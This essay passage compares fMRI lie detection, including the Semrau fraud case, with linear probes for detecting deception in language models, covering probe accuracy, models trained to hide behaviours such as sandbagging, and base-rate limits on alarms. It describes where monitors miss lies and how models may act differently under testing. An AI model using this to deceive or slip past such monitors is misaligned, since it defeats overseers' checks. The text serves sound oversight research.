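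Real suspects also have a reason to resist the test. In the one study with 100% accuracy, accuracy fell to 33% when participants made tiny movements of their fingers and toes. Most participants in this research have been healthy young adults, often students, so the results may not apply to older people or to those with psychiatric conditions.

### *United States v. Semrau*

Lorne Semrau ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and US prosecutors charged him with billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. To support his claim that he had acted in good faith, he had Steven Laken, the founder of Cephos, scan his brain. The first scan, about the billing codes, indicated that he was not being deceptive, but the second, about charges for a separate medical test, indicated that he was. Laken blamed fatigue for the second result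 and repeated that scan two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

The trial court refused to admit the scans, and the jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. In September 2012 a federal appeals court upheld both decisions. Judge Stranch's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012) gives two independent grounds for excluding the scans. Under Rule 702, which requires expert evidence to come from reliable methods, the main problem was the unknown error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was also 63, while Laken's studies had covered people aged 18 to 50.

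Under Rule 403, judges can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury more than it helps. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so Semrau could have withheld a bad result. Laken also could use the scans to judge Semrau's answers only as a whole, and he conceded that Semrau might have lied in some of them.

The third scan troubled the court as well. Laken had testified that the method labelled truthful people as liars 60–70% of the time, and Stranch points out that this could justify retesting anyone until they passed. Retesting would undermine even a much better test. If a test catches a liar 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a liar given three attempts has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of passing at least once.

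A more basic problem was that only Semrau knew whether he had meant to defraud anyone. Researchers who stage a mock crime know who took the watch, but in a real case there is often no ground truth, or known correct answer, to check the detector against. The court therefore questioned both whether anyone had tested the method on real lies and whether such a test was possible.

### Deception probes on language models

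A linear probe can look for deception in a language model by scoring the activations behind each reply, which takes very little extra computation. The best-known example comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how that probe was trained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They left out the end of the statement, so the text might stop at "The blue whale is the…", which is not yet true or false. Since the words are the same in both cases, the probe has to learn what the instruction changed inside the model.

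Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on several kinds of deception, including hiding insider trading, role-playing, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). They reported AUCs above 0.96 on some of these datasets. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

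Natarajan and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUC was 0.689. Its highest score was 0.984, on a game with open instructions to lie, and its lowest was 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which the model lied under pressure. The researchers then trained probes with 57 other pairs of instructions. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

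Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to tell the honest replies from the deceptive ones, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often missed other kinds. These high scores may also come partly from other differences between a dataset's honest and deceptive examples, as in the fMRI studies.

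### Tests on newer models and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran the broadest of the 2026 tests. They prompted 31 open-weight models, with up to a trillion weights, to lie about trivia questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a median of 84%, and all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

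The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of deliberately making mistakes in mathematics. All 13 came from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | Activations during the reply | 85% | 52% |
| Follow-up probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
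| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |
| A second language model as judge | The model's written reasoning and reply | 95–97% | 82% |

The judge did best partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the model's written reasoning. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it usually scored lies higher than honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two.

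*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest replies from four open-weight models. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For one model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A program that checked only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, would have an AUC of 0.916.

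To remove this shortcut, the researchers compared lies and honest replies that both read "I do not know the answer." They built a detector from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. It separated the lies from the honest replies clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest replies, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies across the benchmark on any model.

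### Which obstacles full access removes

Noise is much less of a problem in models than in people. Repeated fMRI scans of people doing the same task have an average reliability of only 0.397, where 1 is perfect, according to *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*. A probe gives the same reply the same score every time. Coverage is not a limit in models either.

One probe works on every copy of a model, so researchers also don't need hours of scans from each individual. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each model and each retrained version, but a computer can generate the training examples.

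Labelled examples of real deception are still hard to get. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right, and researchers often use similar rules. These are instructed lies, like the ones people tell in scanner studies. A model playing a role may also adopt the false belief for the moment, and a model trained to give a false answer may have learned it as a reflex.

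Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that earlier models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. They tested some of their own models for hidden beliefs by giving them tasks that depended on those beliefs. One model denied knowing the user's gender, but used feminine forms when it translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French.

This kind of check is circular, because researchers who show that a model is lying have already detected the lie in some other way. Their test sets therefore leave out the lies that nobody can detect, which may be the most important ones. Labels can also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check one Liars' Bench dataset, it disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels.

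Detectors also have to work in situations unlike those they learned from. Cooney and colleagues investigated why the probes failed on models trained to hide the user's gender. When they instead prompted an ordinary model to hide it, Goldowsky-Dill's probe did no better than guessing, so its problem was the unfamiliar kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 85% on the prompted model, so its failure on the trained models probably came from the training those models received.

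People and models may behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, participants lied about a mock theft, and activity in two brain areas increased during lies only when participants believed a lie detector was on. A lie detector's error rate in tests might therefore not apply elsewhere, even with a complete recording of the brain or network.

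### When one answer in 1,000 is deceptive

Even a detector with a known and stable error rate can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Take one that catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones, when one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest. The detector flags 95 of the first group and 999 of the second, so the share of its alarms that are right is

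95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

Real detectors would do worse at the same rate of deception:

| Detector | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe on role-playing, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 6.8% |
| Highest recall in Al Zami and colleagues' test | 47% | 1% | 4.5% |
| fMRI in the second mock crime | 100% | 67% | 0.15% |

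Better recall would hardly make the detector's alarms more reliable. Even if the detector in the example caught every deceptive reply, only 9.1% of its alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one honest reply in 1,000.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. It is far too low to justify punishing someone or withdrawing a model, but it is quite useful for choosing which replies to examine. An investigator would have to read 1,094 replies instead of 100,000, and would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but that current methods are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

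### Repeating the test and changing the model

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. In the example, the first test flagged 95 deceptive replies and 999 honest ones. The second would also flag about 90 of those deceptive replies but only 10 of the honest ones, so about 90% of the replies flagged by both tests would be deceptive.

An exact replay can't achieve this because it gives the same score. Researchers have to change something, for example by rewording the question or having the model write a new reply. Researchers can repeat a person's scan, but Laken testified that fatigue could affect the results after about two scans.

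Repeating the test stops helping when the remaining errors have a lasting cause. Suppose 200 of the 999 false alarms come from fiction, which probes often misclassify as deception, and recur in every test. After the second test, about 90 deceptive replies and 208 honest ones remain flagged, so only 30% of the alarms are correct. A third test leaves the figure at 30%. Al Zami and colleagues found a detector with this sort of flaw. It flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether true or false. A detector can also miss the same lies repeatedly if it isn't sensitive to that kind of lie.

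Interventions can provide more independent evidence. An investigator can restart the model from just before a suspicious reply, remove the pressure to lie and ask again, which is impossible with a witness who remembers the first interview. If the first reply was "I don't know" and the new one gives the answer, the model probably had the information the first time. This method works for facts but less well for hidden goals, because a model might produce the same denial in any setting.

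Investigators can also alter the activations that the detector reads and see whether the reply changes. In a small test, Al Zami and colleagues used part of their detector to steer a model, which then revealed a hidden fact less often. An alarm can also lead investigators to evidence outside the model, as when Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations to find faulty training data.

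If such a follow-up confirmed 60% of the alarms on real lies and 3% of the false alarms, 57 of the 95 deceptive replies and 30 of the 999 honest ones would stay flagged. About two-thirds of the confirmed alarms would then be right. Nobody has measured these rates for real deception, so the numbers only illustrate how much a different kind of test could add.

Amodei's scan is meant to find a model's tendencies, so it doesn't have to judge every reply correctly. As in fMRI studies, averages are easier to interpret than single cases. An entirely honest model would set off about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 replies, give or take 31, while the model in the example would set off about 1,094. The difference is three times the typical random variation, so researchers could notice it without knowing which replies were deceptive. But if the true false-positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, an honest model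 would set off about 1,100. The comparison therefore requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate, measured on a model that researchers already know to be honest.

Developers could also make the scan unreliable by using it too often. If they retrained a model until it passed, they might remove the deception or only the signs that the detector picks up, and they could not tell which from a clean result. Amodei therefore advises against training models directly on interpretability results and recommends using the scan sparingly to guide changes during training. He compares it to a hidden test set, which is informative only while it stays independent of training.
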